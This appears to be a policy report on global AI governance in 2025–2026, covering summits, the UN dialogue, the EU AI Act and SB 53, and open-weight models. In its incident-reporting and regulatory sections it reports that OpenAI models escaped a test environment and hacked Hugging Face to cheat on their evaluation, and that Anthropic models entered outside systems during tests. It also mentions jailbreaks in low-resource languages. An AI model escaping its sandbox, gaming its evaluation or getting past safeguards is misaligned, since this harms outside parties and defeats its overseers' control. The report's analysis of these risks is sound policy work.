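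AI developers separately promised in Seoul to define the level at which risks become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the AI policy institute IAPS, found that several of these companies had yet to publish the safety frameworks they had pledged.

Krishnamurthy reports in *AI Action Summit* that the Paris summit sidelined discussion of AI risks, and that the United States and Britain did not sign its statement. Vice President J.D. Vance had come to shift the discussion from safety to opportunity. But the statement was about inclusion and sustainability, so the US refusal to sign it can't have been only a rejection of concerns about catastrophic risk.

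A year later, both countries signed in New Delhi, as did China. The official text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), requires very little of them. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and sets no thresholds. It never uses the words "risk", "safety" or "harm", whereas "risk" appears more than fifteen times in the Bletchley text. According to *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the consultancy DGA Group, negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons". They also left out "inclusivity", a central theme of the Indian prime minister's speech.

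Companies also promised less in New Delhi, where they agreed to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. IAPS considers this a retreat from the Seoul commitments. At the same summit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away.

Present harms disappeared from the declarations along with catastrophic ones, and adoption and economic development took their place. The New Delhi text does not mention fraud, deepfakes or bias. The distraction argument therefore does not fully explain summit politics, because today's victims did not gain when governments stopped talking about catastrophe. India did announce that month that platforms would have to take down deepfakes within three hours, but it did so through its own law.

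The change of government in Washington in 2025 and the hosts' own priorities probably did more to weaken the summit texts than the growing number of signatories. The number probably played some part, since any one of 90 governments can object to a sentence. But Bletchley's 28 countries included most of the ones whose consent is hardest to get, and they still agreed on strong language. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after that.

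### What governments told the United Nations

Before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, the United Nations asked a much wider group about their priorities and received more than 1,500 written submissions. One of these, the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), reproduces the question, which let respondents choose up to four priorities from seven themes, including "AI capacity-building" and "safe, secure and trustworthy AI".

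The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, reports in *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups, which included companies, researchers and civil society organisations, put safety first.

It is easy to read too much into this result, because capacity-building could have come first even if most governments also wanted safety. This would have happened if, for example, 80 of 100 governments had chosen capacity-building and 75 had chosen safety. The safety theme also doesn't separate catastrophic risks from present harms, so a respondent who chose it might have been thinking of an engineered pandemic or of a chatbot that gives children dangerous advice.

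The split was also not simply between rich and poor countries. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) called agreed definitions of red lines a critical outcome for the meeting. The alliance wanted these lines to rule out uses of AI that threaten human rights, democracy and social well-being, a broader aim than preventing a loss of control. People in the global South can therefore want firmer limits on AI than their governments ask for.

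Delegations from 163 countries, including more than 60 ministers, came to Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Secretary-General António Guterres set out four priorities, which IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. The United States took part only at working level. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the US speaker, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption and economic growth.

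The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, then identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, since access alone is not enough.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
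- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the United Nations is a distinctive place for countries to meet.

Of Guterres's four priorities, only capacity is prominent in the four areas. They contain no red lines, binding duties or sums of money, and they do not mention catastrophe or loss of control. Tanner and colleagues report that Guterres renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons when he opened the session, but the four areas do not mention weapons.

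The day after the Dialogue ended, 180 officials, researchers, campaigners and company staff met in the same city and pointed out the gaps. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) records that they pressed for red lines and for a duty on developers to keep their systems controllable, and that they called financing the largest and least-discussed part of the gap between countries. In *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, similarly asked for commitments with financing and measurable progress.

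Harm to children is the exception to this vagueness. Three weeks before Geneva, leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies committed to coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Hardly any government has an interest in opposing such measures, so they are a more promising subject for a worldwide agreement than limits on the most capable models.

The Dialogue meets again in New York on 3–4 May 2027, with new co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In more than 500 submissions, contributors asked for the process to continue. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which experts noted that the Dialogue's mandate currently covers only this one further session.

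### The interests behind the rankings

A state without a frontier developer has good reasons to put capacity-building first, even if its ministers fear a catastrophe. It has no power over frontier developers, but it can decide whether its clinics and schools use AI. It also keeps the benefits of having its own engineers and computers, whereas safer frontier models are a global public good that it can leave others to pay for.

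Capacity is also partly a safety measure. At the July meeting in Geneva, researchers from the global South explained that users can get around a model's safeguards much more easily in languages with little training data. Weak institutions also make failures harder to detect. A country with people who can test a chatbot in its main languages will catch harms that an English-language test misses. When a government ranks capacity above safety, it may be asking for the means to handle the harms it sees.

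The American position is the most explicit. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, the White House science adviser Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. Instead of global rules, he offered exports, finance and volunteers to help partner countries use American technology. Kratsios has a point about expensive licensing, which large companies can afford more easily than new ones, but his argument is much weaker against shared tests or incident reports, which would cost a developing country little and might save it from buying a faulty product.

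The United States also has the most to lose from global rules, because they would fall mainly on its companies. The four largest plan to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year, according to Kratsios. But his government is also concerned about catastrophic risk. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* compares the plans that Washington and Beijing published in July 2025, and finds the American one more detailed on testing for biological, nuclear and cyber dangers. Washington treats these as national security questions to settle at home.

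China supports multilateral governance, and its plan promises to help other countries build AI capacity. This suits a country that wants customers for its AI and allies against American export controls. Chinese developers have released many capable models that anyone can download. Experts in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought these models had done more for other countries' capacity than Chinese diplomacy had. They disagreed about whether Beijing would take catastrophic risk seriously before it saw evidence of human-level AI. Just Security concludes that the Chinese and American governments both treat safety as secondary, and that neither wants strong measures that a competitor might ignore.

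The EU has already adopted rules, so it bears part of the burden of caution alone unless others do something similar. In Geneva, its representative warned of a race to the bottom and called for independent science and cross-border preparedness (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). In the same speech, the representative promoted an "AI-first approach" to European industry. The EU has also deferred its AI Act's duties on high-risk systems by 16 months, which suggests it feels the pressure it warned about.

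African governments do not have a single position. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed Bletchley's warning about catastrophe. Twelve African states endorsed the New Delhi text, but Nigeria did not. Still, many African officials and companies want to stop depending on foreign technology. ITEdgeNews' *TICON Africa backs global AI cooperation body* quotes the head of an African industry group who wants the continent to build its own AI capacity rather than remain a consumer of other people's. This gives African governments a reason to deal with whichever supplier offers the most, and two suppliers have been recruiting since December 2025.

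### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply of chips, critical minerals and AI infrastructure among friendly countries. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. At a second summit in June 2026, ten partners joined, including the EU, Germany, Argentina and Kazakhstan, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

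The funding is modest. In July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth $1 million to $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total. The first will help track and speed up shipments of chips and minerals through Panama's ports.

Several experts in the July discussion questioned what Pax Silica has to offer, since it has no public framework or roadmap. Many of its members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. They had reason to worry, because the US order in June had temporarily suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

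China's counterpart is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and ten African states. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

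Experts in the same July discussion also criticized WAICO, describing it as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. They said it had no Western members and few African ones. The claim about African members looks unfair, since African states made up about a third of the founders, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. The doubt about commitments is harder to answer, because WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance after the signing, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, and the Chinese ministry's account names aims and a headquarters but no duties for members.

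Some observers see both bodies mainly as part of a rivalry. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) compares it to the Cold War and thinks the rivals are competing to set the world's norms for AI. Experts at the July discussion feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would together push other countries into two camps. So far, governments have not divided that neatly. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, and neither body's published terms seem to have prevented this.

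Pax Silica deals with supply chains and WAICO with AI cooperation in general. Neither was set up to prevent a catastrophe, and a country can join both without agreeing to test a model or report an accident.

### Could access be traded for safety?

These different priorities leave room for a trade. Richer states would give others computing power, training and access to good models, and the others would support safety rules in return.

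The closest historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for a right to civilian nuclear technology. Altman revived the comparison in New Delhi when he called for an AI body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out those inspections. The treaty is also a warning, because the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and many other members complain that they have not done so.

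The gains for poorer states are fairly clear: equipment, skilled people, and some protection from fraud and faulty products. What richer states would gain is less obvious, since most of the countries on the other side of the trade have no frontier developer to restrain. They could still do useful things:

- refuse to host a company that moves its data centres to escape stricter rules elsewhere;
- investigate criminals who use AI against victims abroad;
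- report failures that occur first in their languages or markets;
- buy only AI systems that have passed agreed tests.

The last of these might matter most. More than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States, according to Kratsios. If enough of their governments insisted on the same tests, developers would have a commercial reason to pass them, whatever the US government's view of global governance. But a poor country that turns away a cheap and useful product hurts itself first, and a rival supplier may offer one with no conditions. The threat would be believable only if the buyers included some large, rich markets.

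### What would make the promises credible

Even when a deal would benefit both sides, each has reason to fear that the other will take the benefits and do nothing in return. In an invented example, a group of rich states offers a country $100 million in computing time and training over five years. In return, the country inspects its large data centres and reports serious AI incidents, which costs it $40 million. The rich states value this work at $150 million, so the country would gain $60 million and they would gain $50 million.

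If the rich states pay everything at the start, the country can keep the $100 million and skip the $40 million of work. If they instead pay $20 million a year for work that costs $8 million a year, a country that stops work in the first year saves $8 million but loses $48 million in gains over the next four, so it does better by keeping its promise. This incentive disappears in the final year, when the country has no future payments to lose, so the parties would have to expect to renew the deal. They would also need a way to check that the inspections had happened.

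Donors have a credibility problem of their own, as the June suspension showed. They can switch off access to a model overnight, but they can't take back an engineer's training or a computer in the recipient's capital. A recipient should therefore prefer training and equipment to subscriptions. Governments sometimes have to cut off a dangerous model for safety, so an agreement could not promise access without exceptions. But it could list the grounds for suspension in advance, such as a failed safety test, and exclude ordinary foreign-policy disputes.

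Recipients would also need to know what is on offer. In Geneva, United Nations officials presented a survey of the organisation's own AI capacity-building. They had counted 623 initiatives across 66 bodies, but only 87 involved more than one body, and training was scarce compared with tools and research products, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. A ministry that wanted a trained inspectorate in return for a safety commitment would have trouble finding anyone able to agree to that.

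The parties may not mean the same thing by access. IAPS found three ideas of "AI sovereignty" at the New Delhi summit. India wanted to develop its own technology, France wanted independence from a few powerful companies, and the United States wanted countries to run American technology under local control. An offer that fits the American idea might look like dependence to India or France.

### Whether any agreement has achieved it

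No AI agreement so far offers capacity-building in return for safety measures. The Bletchley and Seoul texts include both, but neither makes one depend on the other or provides money for capacity-building. In New Delhi, governments took note of a voluntary charter on access to AI resources and asked for no safety measures in return.

The United States does attach conditions to access, though they aren't about safety. Its 2025 plan gives priority in AI exports to countries that join an American alliance and align their export controls against US adversaries, according to Just Security. This suggests governments will accept obligations in return for AI technology. No one has tested whether they would accept safety obligations, but allowing data centre inspections seems a smaller sacrifice than restricting trade with China.

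The largest gap is that even a successful bargain would not bind the United States and China, which develop most frontier models. The experts at the July discussion doubted that the United Nations would produce much of substance unless those two countries first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving models with published weights. Other governments could make a small trade without waiting for that, starting with help that reduces risk by itself, such as training and equipment for testing models in local languages. Both sides would then gain something even if the rest of the deal collapsed.

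## Which measures reduce both kinds of risk, and where do they conflict?

Six measures might reduce both present harms and catastrophic risks: incident reporting, independent safety evaluation, security for model weights, transparency by developers, liability, and the power to withdraw a system. Some do this much better than others.

### Six measures that could serve both aims

Incident reporting has the clearest claim to reducing both present harms and catastrophic risks. If a bank reports that criminals are getting past its telephone checks with a new voice-cloning service, other banks can change their own checks the same week. Developers can learn from each other's near misses in the same way. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday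 with a 36-person team*, reports that the models reached the internet through an unknown flaw in another company's software to cheat on their own evaluation. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, according to Fortune (2026). Any laboratory that reads both accounts can check its own test environment before it runs a more capable model. But incident reporting misses harms that nobody notices, companies have reason to keep quiet about embarrassing ones, and a catastrophe might come without any smaller accident first.

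Whether independent evaluation helps reduce both kinds of risk depends on the test. Qiao and colleagues report that frontier models have carried out multi-step attacks on their own on practice networks without active defences, but could not yet complete a whole attack on a well-defended target. A hospital can use that result to plan its defences against ransomware, and an energy ministry can use it to judge how close an attack on the power grid might be. But an evaluator who tests whether an image generator will undress a real person learns nothing about pathogens, although tests for the two risks can share staff and computers.

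Evaluators can also miss what happens to a model after they test it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a study in which users who retrained a model for their own purposes accidentally weakened its safeguards, and standard tests often failed to detect this.

Securing model weights does less to reduce present harms. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can remove its safeguards and use it to help make a pathogen. They could also rent the model to ransomware gangs, so securing the weights has some present benefit. But people who make sexual deepfakes don't need a stolen frontier model, because they can download a weaker one for free. Security also doesn't help when criminals pay for ordinary access or when the developer publishes the weights.

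Transparency includes both labels on AI-generated video, which help viewers who might otherwise believe a fake, and published safety frameworks, which let outsiders check whether a developer kept its promises before it released a dangerous model. Because Meta's framework was public, Özcan and colleagues could point out that the company had released its most advanced open models without a public assessment against it. However, fraudsters won't label cloned voices, and outsiders can't check a developer's conduct against a vague framework.

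Liability works well for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a voice-cloning service enables $10 million of fraud a year, and a check on the speaker's consent would prevent it for $2 million. A company that must compensate the victims will pay for the check. But suppose a developer worth $100 billion releases a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance would close part of this gap, but no insurer could pay $2 trillion either.

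The power to withdraw an AI system can stop an app that makes fake nude images from people's photographs, and it could stop a frontier agent that had begun to evade its controls. But withdrawal can also cause harm. Qiao and colleagues cite the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and found in 2025 that generative AI depends on a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and trained models. If many banks relied on one model for essential work, switching it off overnight could disrupt them all. Regulators therefore also need milder options, such as restricting what a system can do or restoring an earlier version. None of these measures works on a model whose weights are already on thousands of private computers.

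### Measures that serve mainly one aim

Support for displaced workers helps people whom AI has already harmed, but it does not make AI models safer. According to the Bank of Korea study that Qiao and colleagues cite, employment among people in their fifties rose in the industries where younger workers lost jobs, so younger workers may need support first.

Conversely, a limit on training the most capable models might prevent a loss of control, but it would leave in circulation the voice cloners and image generators that criminals already use. Spending on either measure contributes very little to the other aim, so measures like these are where the two aims compete for a budget.

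### What two laws require

The EU's AI Act covers both kinds of risk, while SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, deals almost entirely with catastrophic risk. The table is based on the text of SB 53 and two guides to the European law, the European Commission's *AI Act* and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

| Law | Duty | Main kind of risk | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
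| AI Act | No social scoring, harmful manipulation or six other practices | Present | In force since February 2025 |
| AI Act | No systems that generate sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Present | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act | Chatbots must identify themselves, and deepfakes must carry labels | Present | In force since August 2026; older systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks |
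| AI Act | Developers of the most advanced models must reduce systemic risks | Both | In force since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| AI Act | Safeguards for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications and scoring credit | Mostly present | Delayed to December 2027 |
| AI Act | The same for AI inside regulated products, such as surgical robots | Mostly present | Delayed to August 2028 |
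| SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model | Catastrophic | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 53 | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state | Catastrophic | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 53 | Developers must not punish staff who warn of catastrophic danger | Catastrophic | In force since January 2026 |

The AI Act's duty on systemic risks most clearly addresses both kinds of risk. ChinaTechNews' *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026) quotes the Commission's list, which includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

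Most of the rules the EU postponed protect people from present harms, while its rules for frontier models went ahead. The European Parliament attributes the delay to late technical standards, although critics who think catastrophic risk displaces present harms might see it as an example of that. The bodies writing the standards for high-risk systems missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. The amendment that delayed these rules also introduced the ban on generating sexual images without consent, so legislators had not lost interest in present harms.

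SB 53 is narrower. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The listed causes are expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades control. Developers must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law does not cover the use of a cloned voice to steal from a pensioner, and California deals with deepfakes in separate laws.

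The two laws also use different measures. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure. It requires developers to say how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to use any, and it gives officials no power to withdraw a model. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while the EU could fine a developer with $10 billion in revenue up to $300 million.

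The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in both the EU AI Act and SB 53, because neither law clearly required a report. Stan calls it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's live systems. Uuk (2026), in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times report that the case fell into a murky area because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, which this one did not. OpenAI might still have had to report it if the models had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, but lawyers could dispute whether that provision applied.

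### Who enforces them

In Europe, the AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share enforcement of the AI Act, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities will handle most high-risk uses. In July 2026 the unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people, Stan reports, and Fortune reported that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

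The same office has to watch for sexually explicit fakes and for cyber threats to public infrastructure. A wave of complaints about fakes could occupy staff it needs for cyber threats. According to Agence Europe, most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That prepares them better to test a model's hacking ability than its ability to help with pathogens.

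A separate Commission team enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which now covers ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Uuk summarises a proposal by the researcher Lena-Maria Böswald that the two teams connect their risk assessments. This would take little extra work and save scarce staff time, since both teams can use a developer's account of its model's dangers.

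National enforcement is further behind. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would act as their single point of contact. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article by 高 (2026) for the Chinese financial newspaper Yicai. The article also reports the AI Office's new power to order a model off the market. The EU can therefore act against a frontier developer sooner than many of its member states can act against a biased hiring system.

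California relies on existing offices rather than a specialist regulator. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with wildfires and earthquakes, receives the incident reports, and only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties. Employees can sue a developer that punishes them for warning of danger. The Office of Emergency Services has to publish its first anonymised summary of the reports in 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell how much developers are reporting.

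### How ready are 24 countries?

For their World Internet Conference study, Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. Thirteen of the countries have high incomes, eight have upper-middle incomes, and three (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) have lower ones. The assessment has six dimensions:

- institutions and organisation;
- technical safety and evaluation;
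- verification and compliance;
- monitoring, early warning and response;
- accountability, including rules for agents, open models and supply chains;
- international coordination and capacity-building.

These contain 22 indicators based on 130 yes-or-no questions. The researchers gave each country one of five grades on each indicator and counted the top two grades as "relatively stable arrangements". They published no overall scores or rankings.

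| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Independent verification | Over 40% |
| Emergency response and review | About 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Under 40% |
| Permissions and responsibility for AI agents | About a third |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Under 30% |
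| Incident and near-miss reporting | About a quarter |
| Controls on deployment, such as approval and suspension | About a fifth |

Countries are better at writing standards and watching for danger than at intervening. Incident reporting, the measure with the strongest case for reducing both kinds of risk, is in reasonable order in about six of the study's 24 countries. The study also matches indicators to risks, and it lists adversarial testing, deployment controls and cross-border warnings under both criminal misuse and catastrophe. Fewer than 40% of the countries have stable arrangements for any of the three. These would be a sensible place to start for governments that disagree about which risk comes first.

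High-income countries did better overall. The lower-income group did about as well overall as the upper-middle-income group, but it includes only three countries, so one government can greatly change its result.

Public documents can show that a law exists, that an agency has a mandate and that someone has published a test, but not whether the inspectors are competent or the agency responds when contacted. For incident reporting, a country needs only an official channel to get the middle grade, even if nobody uses it. The second-highest grade requires a channel, a legal duty to report, and a published record since 2024 of officials receiving or handling a specific incident, so a country that handles incidents well but in secret would miss it.

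The method has other limitations. General cybersecurity and data-protection rules don't count unless they mention AI, so a country that requires hospitals to report every serious computer failure gets no credit for covering failures caused by AI. France, Germany and Italy get credit for directly applicable EU law, regardless of how well their own authorities apply it. A "no" means that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, which will happen more often where government websites are poor. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and warn against applying the results to other countries.

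The figures are therefore more useful for finding gaps than for measuring protection. If a government says it can suspend a dangerous system but there is no public record of it ever doing so, its neighbours have good reason to ask for a demonstration.

### Open-weight models

The two aims conflict most over open-weight models, whose weights are published. For a country without a frontier developer, these are often the cheapest way to get a capable model, adapt it to local languages and keep using it if a foreign supplier cuts off access. Universities can also study them without asking the developer for permission.

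Özcan and colleagues cite GitHub, a code-sharing site, which counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as in 2023. GitHub also reported a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. The evidence on economic value is weaker. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run, but the estimate covers software in general, and they acknowledge that there are few studies of open-weight AI in particular.

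The main argument against publishing a model is that nobody can undo it. A developer that discovers its model helps people make weapons can quickly change the version behind its own website, but not the copies that people have downloaded. Licences are also hard to enforce. Meta's licence forbade military use, for example, but Chinese military projects allegedly used its models anyway. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that, as of July 2025, nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of an open model, but they argue that waiting for proof could be a serious mistake.

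Supporters of openness can reply that a model's risk should be compared with what an attacker could already get. If several equally capable models are available for download, withholding one more protects hardly anyone and deprives honest users. This is a good argument for releasing models behind the frontier, but it fails for the first open model to cross a dangerous threshold, because attackers can't already download an equivalent. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. That figure is old, but any such gap gives governments some time to test the closed model and prepare before similar weights are public.

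Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which developers open a model only as far as the evidence of its safety allows. This seems the most defensible position for catastrophic risk, provided that evaluators test for the relevant risk. Qiao and colleagues distinguish a model's underlying harmful abilities from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The remaining risk matters most for a model on a company's own servers. For an open-weight model, evaluators should remove the safeguards before testing, because some users will remove them too.

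Tiered release would do little about sexual deepfakes, however. An image generator can seriously harm a teenager without coming near any threshold for biological weapons, so a rule based only on catastrophic abilities would allow its release. Legislators have to deal with that harm separately, as the EU did with its ban on systems that generate such images.

Any limit on publication also has to cover more than one country, since one company can withhold a model it considers too dangerous while another publishes a similar one after hardly any testing. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so China's agreement would matter a great deal, and it may be possible to get. Qiao and colleagues, who had Chinese developers among their contributors, suggest releasing models in phases, depending on their capabilities and the risk of misuse, which is close to what the European researchers propose.

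### Disclosure that might help attackers

The attack on Hugging Face supports arguments on both sides of the dispute over disclosure. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post, 高 reports. Without that post, the regulator might not have known about it. But the models had got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. If OpenAI had published the details before that company fixed the flaw, criminals could have used it against everyone else who ran the software.

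This conflict is easier to manage than the one over open weights, because different people can receive different amounts of detail. The software's maker and the regulator need all the details immediately. Other developers need enough to check their own systems, and the public needs to know what happened, who was affected and what the company did about it. The technical details can wait until after the repair.

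SB 53 similarly lets developers black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the omissions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports to the state are exempt from its public records law. A company can hide an embarrassing fact from the public by calling it a security risk. An official who reads the full version can catch this if someone in the office is able to judge the claim.

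A software maker can fix a flaw in weeks, but there is no comparable fix for a pathogen that a model helped to design. The case for permanently withholding test questions and detailed results from the public is therefore much stronger for biological risks than for software flaws, even though independent researchers could then check less of what developers claim.

### Strict rules where regulators are scarce

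Governments still building capacity worry that strict early rules will do them more harm than good. Europe's experience partly supports them. The EU has wealthy members and a long history of product regulation, yet most of its governments missed the AI Act's deadline for naming a contact office. A poorer country that copied the whole Act might produce a law that nobody could apply, and its start-ups would still need legal advice about it.

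Even in Europe, the regulatory burden is in dispute. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the recent changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy time. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) opposes deregulation and asks the Commission to focus on enforcement, because the Act's safeguards protect fundamental and consumer rights. Both have a point about the delay. It does little for companies that will face the same duties in December 2027, and until then it leaves people with less protection if, for example, a faulty system refuses them a loan.

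The burden of a rule also depends on who has to follow it. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to AI developers above a revenue limit, and most developing countries have none that large. These countries could copy those duties at almost no cost to local firms, although they would have little means of enforcing them against a developer abroad. Detailed duties on everyone who uses AI for hiring or lending would be more burdensome, because thousands of local employers and banks would have to comply and the state would have to inspect them.

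Waiting also harms these countries, since the fraud and faulty products reach them anyway. They can begin with duties that need few specialists. Qiao and colleagues suggest common fields for incident reports, low-cost public tools in local languages, and gradual steps towards accepting other countries' test results. A ministry could open a reporting channel with one or two officials, require banks and hospitals to use it, and publish what it did about each serious case. By the study's criteria, that would earn the second-highest grade in incident reporting, which about three-quarters of the 24 countries have not reached.

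## What research on the risks of advanced AI can rival countries do together?

Rival governments can exchange incident reports without letting each other into their laboratories. Joint research usually needs closer contact, which carries more risk. Safety research can make AI more capable as well as safer, reveal secrets or weaknesses, and give a hostile partner a chance to do damage.

Developers train most chatbots partly by having people rate the answers and rewarding the model for the ones the raters prefer. This makes a model less likely to give harmful answers but also improves its performance, so a country that shared a better version of the method would help its rival build better products. Ordinary research has had this effect before. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced a network design that greatly advanced AI everywhere.

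Despite their countries' rivalry, American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. These figures exclude 2023 and later years.

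The US and Chinese governments have done much less. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) call the results of the governments' official talks modest. The talks began in Geneva in May 2024, and the most significant result came that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons.

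### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues look for four risks in any proposed project:

- It could advance the most capable AI worldwide, including abilities that are dangerous.
- It could help the rival's AI more than one's own.
- It could expose other national secrets. To estimate what an AI-enabled cyberattack would do to a power grid, for example, researchers may need to know where the grid is weak.
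- It could let a partner do harm directly, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then apply these criteria to four areas of research. The table condenses their assessment.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable if partners check only claims they all know about | Possible, especially with inspections or chip designs | A backdoor could make a cheat look compliant |
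| Protocols and best practices | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Avoidable by choice of topic | Little direct risk, but states may bend standards to suit themselves |
| Shared infrastructure | Possible, because the tools have many uses | Possible, but partners would probably notice | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, or hidden backdoors |
| Evaluations | Unlikely directly | Possible if partners share ways to draw out a model's best performance | Likely for cyberattacks and weapons, unlikely for false or biased content | Low for shared test questions, higher for access to models |

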